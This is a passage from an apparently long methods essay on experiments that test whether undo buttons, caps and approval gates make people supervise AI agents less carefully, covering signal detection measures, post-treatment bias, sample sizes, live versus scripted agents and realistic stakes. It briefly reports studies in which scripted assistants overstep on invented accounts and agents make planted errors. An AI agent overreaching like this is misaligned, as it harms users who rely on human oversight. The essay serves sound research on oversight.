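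A lower hit rate can mean that people have become worse at recognizing errors or more reluctant to object. Signal detection theory separates the two, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2025), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people looking for inaccurate and unfair AI output. Stanislaw and Todorov give the formulas

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

where H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The first measure, d′, is the ability to tell errors from correct work, and a value of zero means that the person cannot do so at all. The criterion, c, is higher when people are less ready to object.

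| Invented result | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No net | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Undo, less ready to object | 50% | 6% | 1.55 | 0.78 |
| Undo, less able to tell | 50% | 15% | 1.04 | 0.52 |

Undo lowers the hit rate by 10 points in both cases. In the middle row, people recognize errors as well as before but let more doubtful actions pass, which may be sensible if they can reverse them later. In the last row, people are worse at recognizing errors.

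With only seven errors, some people will find all of them or none, which makes z infinite. A standard remedy is to add 0.5 to the numbers of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the numbers of wrong and correct actions. Someone who finds all seven errors then has a hit rate of 7.5/8, or 94%. Stanislaw and Todorov report that supporters of this correction recommend it for every participant, not just those with extreme scores. *Functions for traditional and multilevel approaches to signal detection theory* (2009) argues instead for multilevel models, which analyse everyone's judgements together while allowing for differences between people.

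These formulas also assume that the evidence for errors and for correct work is equally variable. Researchers cannot test this assumption with simple yes-or-no objections, but they could test it by asking participants to rate how sure they are that each action is wrong.

A low d′ may also mean that people didn't look at the evidence. To measure skill separately from effort, the software could open the evidence for free on a few randomly chosen tasks in every group. Eye tracking could show whether people who open an invoice actually read it. *Looks Fine to Me* recorded programmers' gaze along with their actions.

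### Calculating the offset

In the assigned block, the researcher can calculate the offset in three steps:

1. Suppose people without a net miss 40% of the seven errors. That is 2.8 errors, or 280 points of harm.
2. Apply the net to those same errors. If it recovers 80%, the harm falls to 56 points, an expected reduction of 224.
3. Suppose people with the net miss 50%. That is 3.5 errors, or 70 points after recovery, so the actual reduction is 210.

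The offset is 1 − 210/224, or about 6%, so a clear loss of vigilance can cancel very little of a strong safety net's benefit. If the net recovered only 30% of losses, the same fall in detection would produce an offset of 58%.

The offset for the menu includes harm from tasks that people would otherwise have refused. If participants follow the model, one safety net raises harm on the menu from 15 to 21.6 points, whereas harm would have fallen to 3 points if they had not changed their behaviour. The offset is 155%, but participants' expected earnings rise from 9 to 62.4 points. Experimenters who report this offset should therefore also report completed value.

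A gate has no comparable offset. It recovers nothing by itself, so predicting its benefit requires assuming how often people will deny a wrong action.

### When the net changes what people delegate

An easy mistake is to compare error detection only on the tasks people chose to delegate. Suppose everyone catches 80% of errors in routine tasks and 40% in risky ones, with or without undo. Without undo, they delegate ten routine tasks, which contain one error on average. With undo, they also delegate ten risky tasks, which contain three errors on average. Overall detection falls from 80% to 50%, although nobody has become less vigilant.

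Comparing only risky tasks does not solve the problem, because the people who delegate them with undo may differ from those who delegate them without it. If only careful checkers delegate risky tasks without undo, adding undo will bring in less careful people and lower the average rate of checking, even if no individual checks less. The bias could also run the other way. If only reckless people delegate without undo, the cautious people who join them when it is available could raise the average and hide a real decline in checking.

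Statisticians call this post-treatment bias. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, explain that the bias can be in either direction and of any size. They found that 35 of 75 experimental studies in three leading political science journals used practices that could cause it. In one reanalysis, dropping cases and adding controls based on players' behaviour made a non-significant effect significant.

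Coppock (2019) describes a study in which researchers emailed election officials under different names. Officials answered 70.5% of emails from non-Latino white names and 64.8% of those from Latino names. The researchers then compared how friendly the replies were, but the name had already affected who replied. Yan's comparison of approval rates has the same weakness, because the rules group saw only the prompts that their own rules had let through.

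One remedy is the assigned block, in which everyone supervises the same 70 tasks. Undo cannot change which errors participants face in this block, so any difference in detection between the groups comes from how they supervise. The block comes after participants choose tasks from the menu but before they supervise the tasks they chose, so everyone enters it with the same experience of the agent. However, people may check assigned tasks differently from tasks they chose.

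The other remedy is to assign undo after the choice. Participants choose from the menu knowing they have a 50% chance of getting undo, and the computer then reveals whether they have it. Guber and colleagues' insurance experiment similarly recorded choices before the computer determined who was insured. The assignment cannot affect a choice already made, so the researcher can compare detection on the chosen tasks between participants with and without undo.

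This version also shows how people supervise risky tasks without undo, including tasks they might never choose if they knew they would not have it. In the model, a 50% chance of undo makes a risky task worth 2.6 points on average, so people should delegate it. But this version cannot measure how undo affects task choice, because everyone has the same chance of getting undo when they choose. Measuring the effects on both supervision and task choice requires a separate sample for each.

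### How many people

Suppose the researcher wants to detect a fall in the hit rate from 60% to 50%. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, the number of independent judgements needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5)/(0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

One person's judgements are not independent, because someone who catches one error is more likely to catch the next. If each person judges m errors and the within-person correlation is ρ, the researcher needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many judgements. With seven errors and a correlation of 0.2, this factor is 2.2:

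385 × 2.2/7 = 121 people per group

Doubling the number of errors to 14 reduces this only to 99 people, and adding more cannot bring it below 77. A correlation of 0.4 with seven errors would raise it to 187, so a pilot should estimate the correlation first.

"Group" here means everyone with undo or everyone without it. The whole experiment therefore needs about 242 people, or 31 (rounded up) in each of the eight combinations, to detect an average effect of undo this large. The same sample gives similar power for the cap and the gate.

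Estimating an interaction, such as undo mattering less when there is also a cap, takes far more people than estimating a main effect. As Gelman (2023) explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, the estimate is a difference between two differences, each based on half the sample, so its standard error is twice that of a main effect. If the interaction is also half as large as the main effect, the ratio of effect to error falls to a quarter, and the sample must be 4² = 16 times as large to make up for it.

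For example, undo might reduce detection by 12.5 points without a cap and 7.5 points with one. The average effect is 10 points and the interaction is 5 points, so detecting the interaction would take about 3,900 people. With 242 people, the chance of detecting it would be about 10%, and statistically significant estimates would average more than three times the true size.

The multiplier depends on the pattern of effects. If undo reduced detection by 10 points without a cap and had no effect with one, the interaction would be 10 points and the main effect 5, and about 970 people would be enough to detect either. The model predicts this kind of pattern for inspections of routine tasks, because either safety net alone is enough to stop these inspections. In an intermediate case from Data Colada, a blog about research methods, a second factor removes 70% of an effect, and a study that needed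 100 people in two groups needs 800 in four to detect the interaction.

The interaction among all three safety nets has a standard error four times that of a main effect, so a realistic plan is to test the three main effects and report the interactions as estimates with wide intervals.

### Preparing participants

Participants will know whether they have an undo button, but they do not need to know that other people's screens are different. *Considerations of trial design and conduct in behavioral interventions* suggests keeping participants blind to the hypothesis when they cannot be blind to the treatment. An invitation that describes the study as being about "office software" reveals less about the hypothesis than one that mentions "risk and safety features". Anyone who scores written comments should not know which group each comment came from.

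Montgomery and colleagues advise putting attention checks before random assignment. An undo option might itself make people less attentive, so excluding those who fail a check after assignment could bias the result. Participants should still answer questions about how their safety net works, but those who get one wrong should see the explanation again and retry rather than be excluded from the study.

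Questions about personality or attitudes to risk should also come first, although they can make people think about risk and change how they respond to the safety net. Blackwell (2025) analyses this trade-off. Asking the questions in a separate session several days earlier should reduce this effect.

In practice tasks, the agent should make errors at the stated rate, and participants should use their safety net at least once. The researcher can then ask participants how many of the 70 assigned tasks they expect the agent to get right. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) measured beliefs similarly, by asking people to guess how many questions an AI agent would predict correctly.

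### Repeated sessions and a failure of the net

To find out whether people become careless over weeks, the researcher could invite them back for three more sessions, with equally difficult errors early and late in each. Some will drop out, perhaps more in one group than another. If 10% of a group leaves and the rest catch 50% of errors, the whole group's rate would have been between 45% (if those who left had caught nothing) and 55% (if they had caught everything). The researcher can report these bounds without assuming anything about why people left.

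The last session can include an unannounced failure of undo. To avoid lying, the experimenter should tell participants from the start that undo occasionally fails, without saying when. A random half of the undo group then presses the button and learns that the file could not be restored.

If the half of participants whose undo fails inspect the agent's work more afterwards, they may be reacting to the lost points rather than to the failure. A comparison group without undo should therefore lose the same number of points at the same moment. The failure has to come late in the experiment because it could change how participants treat the safety net from then on.

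### Preregistration

A preregistered plan should specify one main outcome for each safety net, the exclusion criteria, the formula for the offset, and what happens if one group turns out too small. Yan recruited extra people only for the rules group. Randomly assigning all the new recruits across every group would have kept the groups comparable.

A researcher who hopes to show that undo is harmless must also decide in advance how large a loss of vigilance would matter, because a non-significant difference is not enough to show equivalence. Yan set no such margin for the completion of required actions, and so did not claim that the three permission designs were equivalent on that measure.

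### Scripted agents and live models

A scripted agent performs the same actions for everyone, so the researcher can score every objection. Yan's agent followed a script in two orders, which kept the overreach actions from clustering at the end. Established tools for browser experiments, such as jsPsych and oTree, should be enough for a study like this with one participant at a time.

A live model is more realistic than a script because it can respond to whatever a participant asks. But its errors vary from person to person, and the experimenter has to find them before calculating a hit rate. Students in the study by Pochampally and colleagues used a live agent that actually sent email, whereas a script could only have imitated sending it.

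Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) show in *Choose Your Agent* that an experiment with a live AI can measure performance precisely. Their 243 participants traded coloured chips in groups of three, and the researchers set how much each colour was worth to each player. An AI based on Gemini 2.5 Flash offered advice in one game, commented on players' own proposals in another, and could act for them in a third. More participants preferred the game with advice (44%) than the one with delegation (19%), but only delegation significantly increased the groups' total gains.

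Players decided on each turn whether to use the AI, so Zhu and colleagues estimated the effect of having access to delegation separately from the effect of using it. For individuals, the effect of use was about 1.5 times as large as the effect of access, although the evidence for that gain was only suggestive. An experiment on undo needs the same distinction, because an undo button can change how someone delegates even if they never press it.

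A compromise is to have a real model produce the work in advance and show the same output to everyone in a group. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* did this in a study of 56 people who judged answers about videos. Other features of that study are worth avoiding. Some participants saw a benchmark's correct answers presented as AI output. Only people recruited later saw deliberate errors, so the effect of errors could be confused with differences between the two sets of recruits. Participants also said what they would delegate in future but did not delegate anything.

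Two newer platforms support live models directly. *Deliberate Lab* (Qian, 2025) describes open-source software for real-time experiments with people and AI agents. In a year, 88 experimenters used it with 9,195 participants. *Pairit* (Ju and Aral, 2026) presents a platform on which agents can also edit shared documents and change the state of an experiment. One file specifies the pages, random assignment, prompts and agents, so other researchers can inspect the whole design. The simulated office could run inside Pairit as a custom web page. Ju and Aral co-founded the company that maintains the platform.

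Live models also make an experiment harder to repeat. Pairit records the model, its settings, the prompts and the output, but Ju and Aral acknowledge that other laboratories may not be able to get the same version of a commercial model. *Should I State or Should I Show?* at least identifies the dated version of Claude Opus 4.5 it used.

It makes sense to run the eight-group experiment with a script first, then repeat the most important comparison with a live model. In the live version, software could replace a random tenth of the agent's correct actions with errors written in advance. The model may also make mistakes of its own, and graders who do not know which group each participant was in would need to look for these. Otherwise, a participant who rightly objected to one would be recorded as raising a false alarm.

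## Whether laboratory stakes are real enough

Participants in the simulated office can lose only points. Researchers cannot ethically delete people's records, send embarrassing messages in their names or empty their bank accounts to test whether an undo button makes them careless. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* recommends incentives that make people's choices more consequential, but only if the interaction stays low-risk and harmless.

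The table grades six studies by what a bad decision could cost the participant.

| Study | Payment | What could go wrong | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | None | An invented user's data reaches the wrong person | None |
| *Looks Fine to Me* | For time only | A practice program contains a defect | None |
| Yan | $10 for about 11 minutes | A scripted assistant oversteps on invented accounts | None |
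| Pochampally and colleagues | $20 for about 45 minutes | A live agent mishandles invented documents or a test email account | Almost none |
| Biswas and colleagues | £2.25, plus up to £3 for performance | The bonus shrinks | Small |
| *Should I State or Should I Show?* | $5, plus the result of one lottery choice | The AI picks a lottery the participant likes less | Small |

### Real and hypothetical money

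In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury (2002) tested whether people take the same risks with imaginary money as with real money. Participants made ten choices between a safer gamble, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of winning the higher prize in either gamble rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. Someone who cared only about average winnings would choose the safer gamble four times and then switch.

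Holt and Laury then multiplied the prizes by 20, 50 or 90, so that the largest was $346.50. Most participants faced the large prizes only after making the same choices for small ones, which could have affected the results. Holt and Laury therefore ran a new experiment in 2004 that included groups that each saw only one version. The table gives the average number of safe choices.

| Size of prizes | Real, 2002 | Hypothetical, 2002 | Real, separate groups | Hypothetical, separate groups |
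|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.2 | not tested | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| 20 times | 6.0 | 4.9 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| 50 times | 6.8 | 5.1 | not tested | not tested |
| 90 times | 7.2 | 5.3 | not tested | not tested |

People became more cautious as real prizes grew, but hardly reacted to the size of hypothetical prizes. Only 19 people played for 50 times the original prizes and 18 for 90 times, but separate groups also showed the effect at 20 times the original prizes.

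Small real payments may be little better than none. In *On the (Ir)Relevance of Monetary Incentives in Risk Preference Elicitation Experiments* (2020), Hackethal, Kirchler and colleagues gave four standard risk tasks to 1,727 students, private investors and professional investors. Some received only a fixed fee, while others could also win up to €60 (€15 for students). The chance to win money made no systematic difference in 10 of 12 comparisons. In the other two, it made students and professional investors slightly more cautious on Holt and Laury's task.

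*The effects of financial incentives in experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 studies and found that pay seldom changed average choices between gambles but often improved performance on tasks where attention helps. In one memory test using accountants' checklists, people recalled 12.0 items when paid for each one and 9.8 when paid a flat fee. Most such effects came from introducing a payment rather than increasing it.

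Even very large payments don't guarantee better judgement. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues gave 1,236 students in Nairobi reasoning problems that people often get wrong. The highest stakes were 100 times the usual laboratory payment and, by their estimate, more than a month's income. Students took 40% longer to respond but did little or no better.

These results suggest that a flat fee is a particular problem for measuring vigilance, because reading an agent's list of deletions is dull. A small bonus for each error found may be enough to fix that. In experiments on task choice, a few dollars cannot reproduce people's caution about large losses, so participants will probably delegate riskier tasks in the lab than they would at home.

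### Money the experimenter has just given

The money participants can lose is usually money they received minutes earlier. They may treat it as a windfall and mind losing it less than their own savings. This differs from the original house money effect, which is taking more risk after winning a gamble. *Windfall Gains and House Money* separates the two and finds that windfalls consistently make people more willing to take risks, while earlier winnings do so much less often. In an experimental financial market, Ackert, Church and Deaves (2006) found that traders who started with more cash bid more.

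Rüdisser, Flepp and Franck (2025), in *Do casinos pay their customers to become risk-averse?*, note that experiments comparing windfalls with people's own money have produced contradictory results. If windfalls do make people take more risks, participants in an agent experiment will delegate more and check less than real users, with or without a safety net.

### Disasters that never happen

If an agent makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 actions, there is a 93% chance that a session of 70 actions will contain no serious mistakes. Experimenters therefore plant far more errors than a good agent would make, which probably keeps participants more alert than they would be at home.

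Telling people the error rate may also make them more careful. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) found that people who read the odds of a gamble acted as if rare outcomes were more likely than they were. People who learned the odds by trying the gamble did the opposite, partly because they had seen few or no rare outcomes. Participants in the simulated office read the agent's error rate, whereas most users have only their own experience.

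One regular AI user interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* said they checked the system's work at first and then stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." The programmers in the main experiment seemed more careful just after a visible failure, so a laboratory session full of errors may keep participants alert when real users would have stopped checking.

### Other people and the experimenter

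Sending a simulated email by mistake can't embarrass the sender or harm the recipient, as sending a real one can. Yan's participants gave up no privacy by letting the assistant read invented bank transactions and messages. Some of the overreach they approved might have alarmed them if it had involved their own accounts.

A simulation can still prompt some concern. In Pochampally and colleagues' study, students strongly wanted the agent to ask before emailing a professor, even from a test account. A researcher could also deduct real money from a charity donation for each undetected error. This would show whether people check more when an error harms others, though it would not reproduce embarrassment.

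Being in an experiment can also make participants more or less careful than usual. One programmer in *Looks Fine to Me* put in less effort because "these tasks felt low stakes". Another failed a task in the first round, suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly in the second.

### When a bias cancels out

A safety-net experiment measures the difference between two groups, so a bias that affects both equally may not change the result. Suppose that outside the laboratory 40% of people would delegate a risky task without an undo option and 60% would with one. If playing with money they were given makes people bolder and adds 10 percentage points to both figures, the experiment still finds the true difference of 20 points. But if the task feels so harmless that 95% delegate it without an undo option, the option can add at most 5 points.

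In the inbox model, the stakes can determine which effect appears. Only the size of the loss varies in the table; the task is always the routine one, and the net always recovers 80% of any loss. The last two columns describe someone who has to supervise the task whether or not they would have chosen it.

| Loss a person feels from an error | Delegates without net | Delegates with net | Checks without net | Checks with net |
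|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| $100 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| $500 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When the possible loss is $20, the safety net doesn't change what people do. At $100 it leads them to stop checking, and at $500 it leads them to delegate a task they would otherwise have refused to delegate. A low-stakes experiment could therefore miss a large effect on which tasks people delegate, or find a drop in checking that would disappear if errors cost more. The best way to guard against both problems is to run the experiment at several stakes and see whether the effect changes.

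Shrinking every gain and loss in proportion would leave these decisions the same, but researchers cannot shrink the time it takes to read an invoice. Suppose the 2,000-point budget in the simulated office is worth $10. Without a net, inspecting a routine task gains an average of 5 points, or 2.5 cents, after the inspection fee. If reading the invoice takes 20 seconds and the participant values their time at $12 an hour, that time is worth 6.7 cents. Someone who can leave early should therefore skip the inspection, even though it would earn them points on average. The budget would have to be worth about $27 to make the inspection worthwhile. A fixed session length would also help, because participants could not leave early by skipping inspections.

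Demand effects are less likely to cancel out, because only one group sees the undo button. If participants in that group react to what they think the button is for, their reaction would look like an effect of being able to undo.

### Do laboratory risk tasks predict real risk-taking?

Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking, including questions about attitudes to risk, reports of risky activities such as smoking, and paid laboratory tasks. Answers to the attitude questions shared a common factor that was stable over six months and related to the reported activities. Results from the laboratory tasks correlated only weakly with those answers and with one another.

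Questionnaires may have an advantage partly because they are compared with other self-reports. But a later study of a representative panel of Dutch adults, *Do measures of risk attitude in the laboratory predict behavior under risk in and outside of the laboratory?* (Charness, Garcia and colleagues, 2020), also found that laboratory tasks predicted real behaviour poorly. The laboratory measures were related to other financial decisions in the laboratory, but not to the financial, health and employment decisions people made outside it.

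Hackethal and colleagues cite a more encouraging 2011 result by Dohmen and colleagues. Answers to a single unpaid question about willingness to take risks strongly predicted choices in a lottery experiment and were also the best predictor of risky behaviour in everyday life.

A balloon-task score is therefore a poor way to identify users who would become reckless with an undo button. Unstable scores are less of a problem in a randomized comparison, which measures an average change rather than ranking individuals, and a larger sample can compensate for them. But a larger sample cannot show that a change seen in a simulated office would also occur in someone's own inbox.

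### Participants who use a language model

Online participants may not be doing the work themselves. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on eight real-effort tasks, in which economists pay people for tedious work so that performance reflects effort. They gave each model a screenshot of each task 20 times, as a participant might.

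| Task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Adding three numbers | 100% |
| Finding two numbers that sum to 10 | 97.6% |
| Decoding letters | 94.1% |
| Continuing a number sequence | 90.0% |
| Copying distorted text | 77.4% |
| Copying a string of symbols | 37.0% |
| Counting zeros in a grid | 27.2% |
| Small Sudoku | 25.0% |

The best models averaged 82.5%, and someone who chose the best model for each task would have reached 93.1%. At 25 cents per correct answer, every model earned more than it cost to run, with average profits of $2.66 to $3.92 per 20 attempts.

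Belotti and colleagues recommend visual tasks such as counting zeros, but these can only be a temporary defence. One model already counted the zeros correctly 85% of the time, and the newest models tested were from March 2026.

Belotti and colleagues also suggest comparing performance with and without pay. Offering the models money did not change their accuracy, whereas people might try harder. But the Nairobi students barely improved with very large payments, so unchanged accuracy does not prove that a model did the work. The students' response times did change, which makes timing a useful additional sign. Belotti and colleagues also recommend looking for learning and fatigue, since the models' accuracy stayed flat over repeated attempts.

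In an experiment on undo, participants could upload each invoice to a model and copy its verdict. Suppose a fifth of each group did this and found the same share of errors with or without undo. A true 10-point fall in detection would then appear as 8 points, and detecting it would require a sample about 56% larger. The bias would be worse if people without undo used models more because their errors cost more.

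Other forms of cheating are already common enough to matter. Biswas and colleagues excluded 35 of 293 submissions for breaking integrity rules, such as trying to access the experiment's stored solutions. Supervision in a laboratory makes this much harder. Researchers running online experiments can record copying and switching between windows, but if they exclude cheaters after random assignment, they should also report the results with everyone included.

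### Making the stakes more real

Participants could earn their budget before they put it at risk. If people take more risks because the money is a windfall, earning it through half an hour of work should make them behave more like real users. *Asset Integration, Risk Taking and Loss Aversion in the Laboratory* (2019) describes a related procedure designed to make losing an experimenter's cash feel like a real loss. Online participants could have a language model do the work for them, so this remedy works best under supervision.

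Experimenters could also pay a large amount to a few randomly drawn participants, as Mol and colleagues did with one person in their flood experiment. Giving one person in 50 a budget of $500 costs an average of $10 per participant. But people may treat a 2% chance of $500 as if it were $10. Holt and Laury acknowledge that drawing one decision at random for payment probably dilutes the incentive, and their strongest results came from large payments that everyone received.

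*High Stakes Behavior with Low Payoffs* proposes using small payments to induce the preferences people show when stakes are high. For example, a researcher could make each additional point worth less than the one before, which gives participants a reason to avoid risk. This method can reproduce a known level of caution, but it cannot show how cautious people would be about losing their own records.

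Participants could also bring their own files or email. The agent would work on a protected copy, and participants would lose money for each harmful action they missed. People know which of their own messages matter, so this should make error detection more realistic. But they would also know that the originals were safe. The copy would also contain messages from people who had not agreed to take part. No published agent experiment appears to have compared this design with one that uses invented files.

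Professionals' relevant skills can change the results considerably. In *Looks Fine to Me*, beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Skill does not remove the temptation to save effort, since Dell'Acqua's professional recruiters worked less when they had a better AI.

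Professionals studied in their own jobs face real consequences, but such samples can be narrow. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, studied 17 developers who use agents. Twelve of them worked for the same technology company, and participants mostly delegated small tasks.

Researchers could make a simulated loss feel real by deceiving participants, for example by telling them that the agent had just emailed their employer. That lie would distress participants and undermine their consent. It could also make people doubt what researchers tell them in later studies, which is why experimental economists generally avoid deception. Such doubt is especially a problem for experiments on undo, because participants have to believe that the undo button works.

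A field trial avoids most of these problems. An email provider could give a new undo feature to a random half of its users immediately and to the rest a month later, as the PROUD trial did with PrEP. Users would risk their own messages and reputations and have time to form habits.

Such a trial needs far more people than a laboratory experiment because serious losses are rare. If 1% of users lose something important in a month and undo reduces this to 0.7%, the provider needs about 14,700 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The provider cannot ethically plant harmful errors in people's accounts, so it would have to audit a sample of the agent's actions, with permission, to find errors that users missed. Withholding a feature that already protects people would be hard to justify, but a provider could test an extension, such as keeping deleted messages for 60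 days instead of 30.
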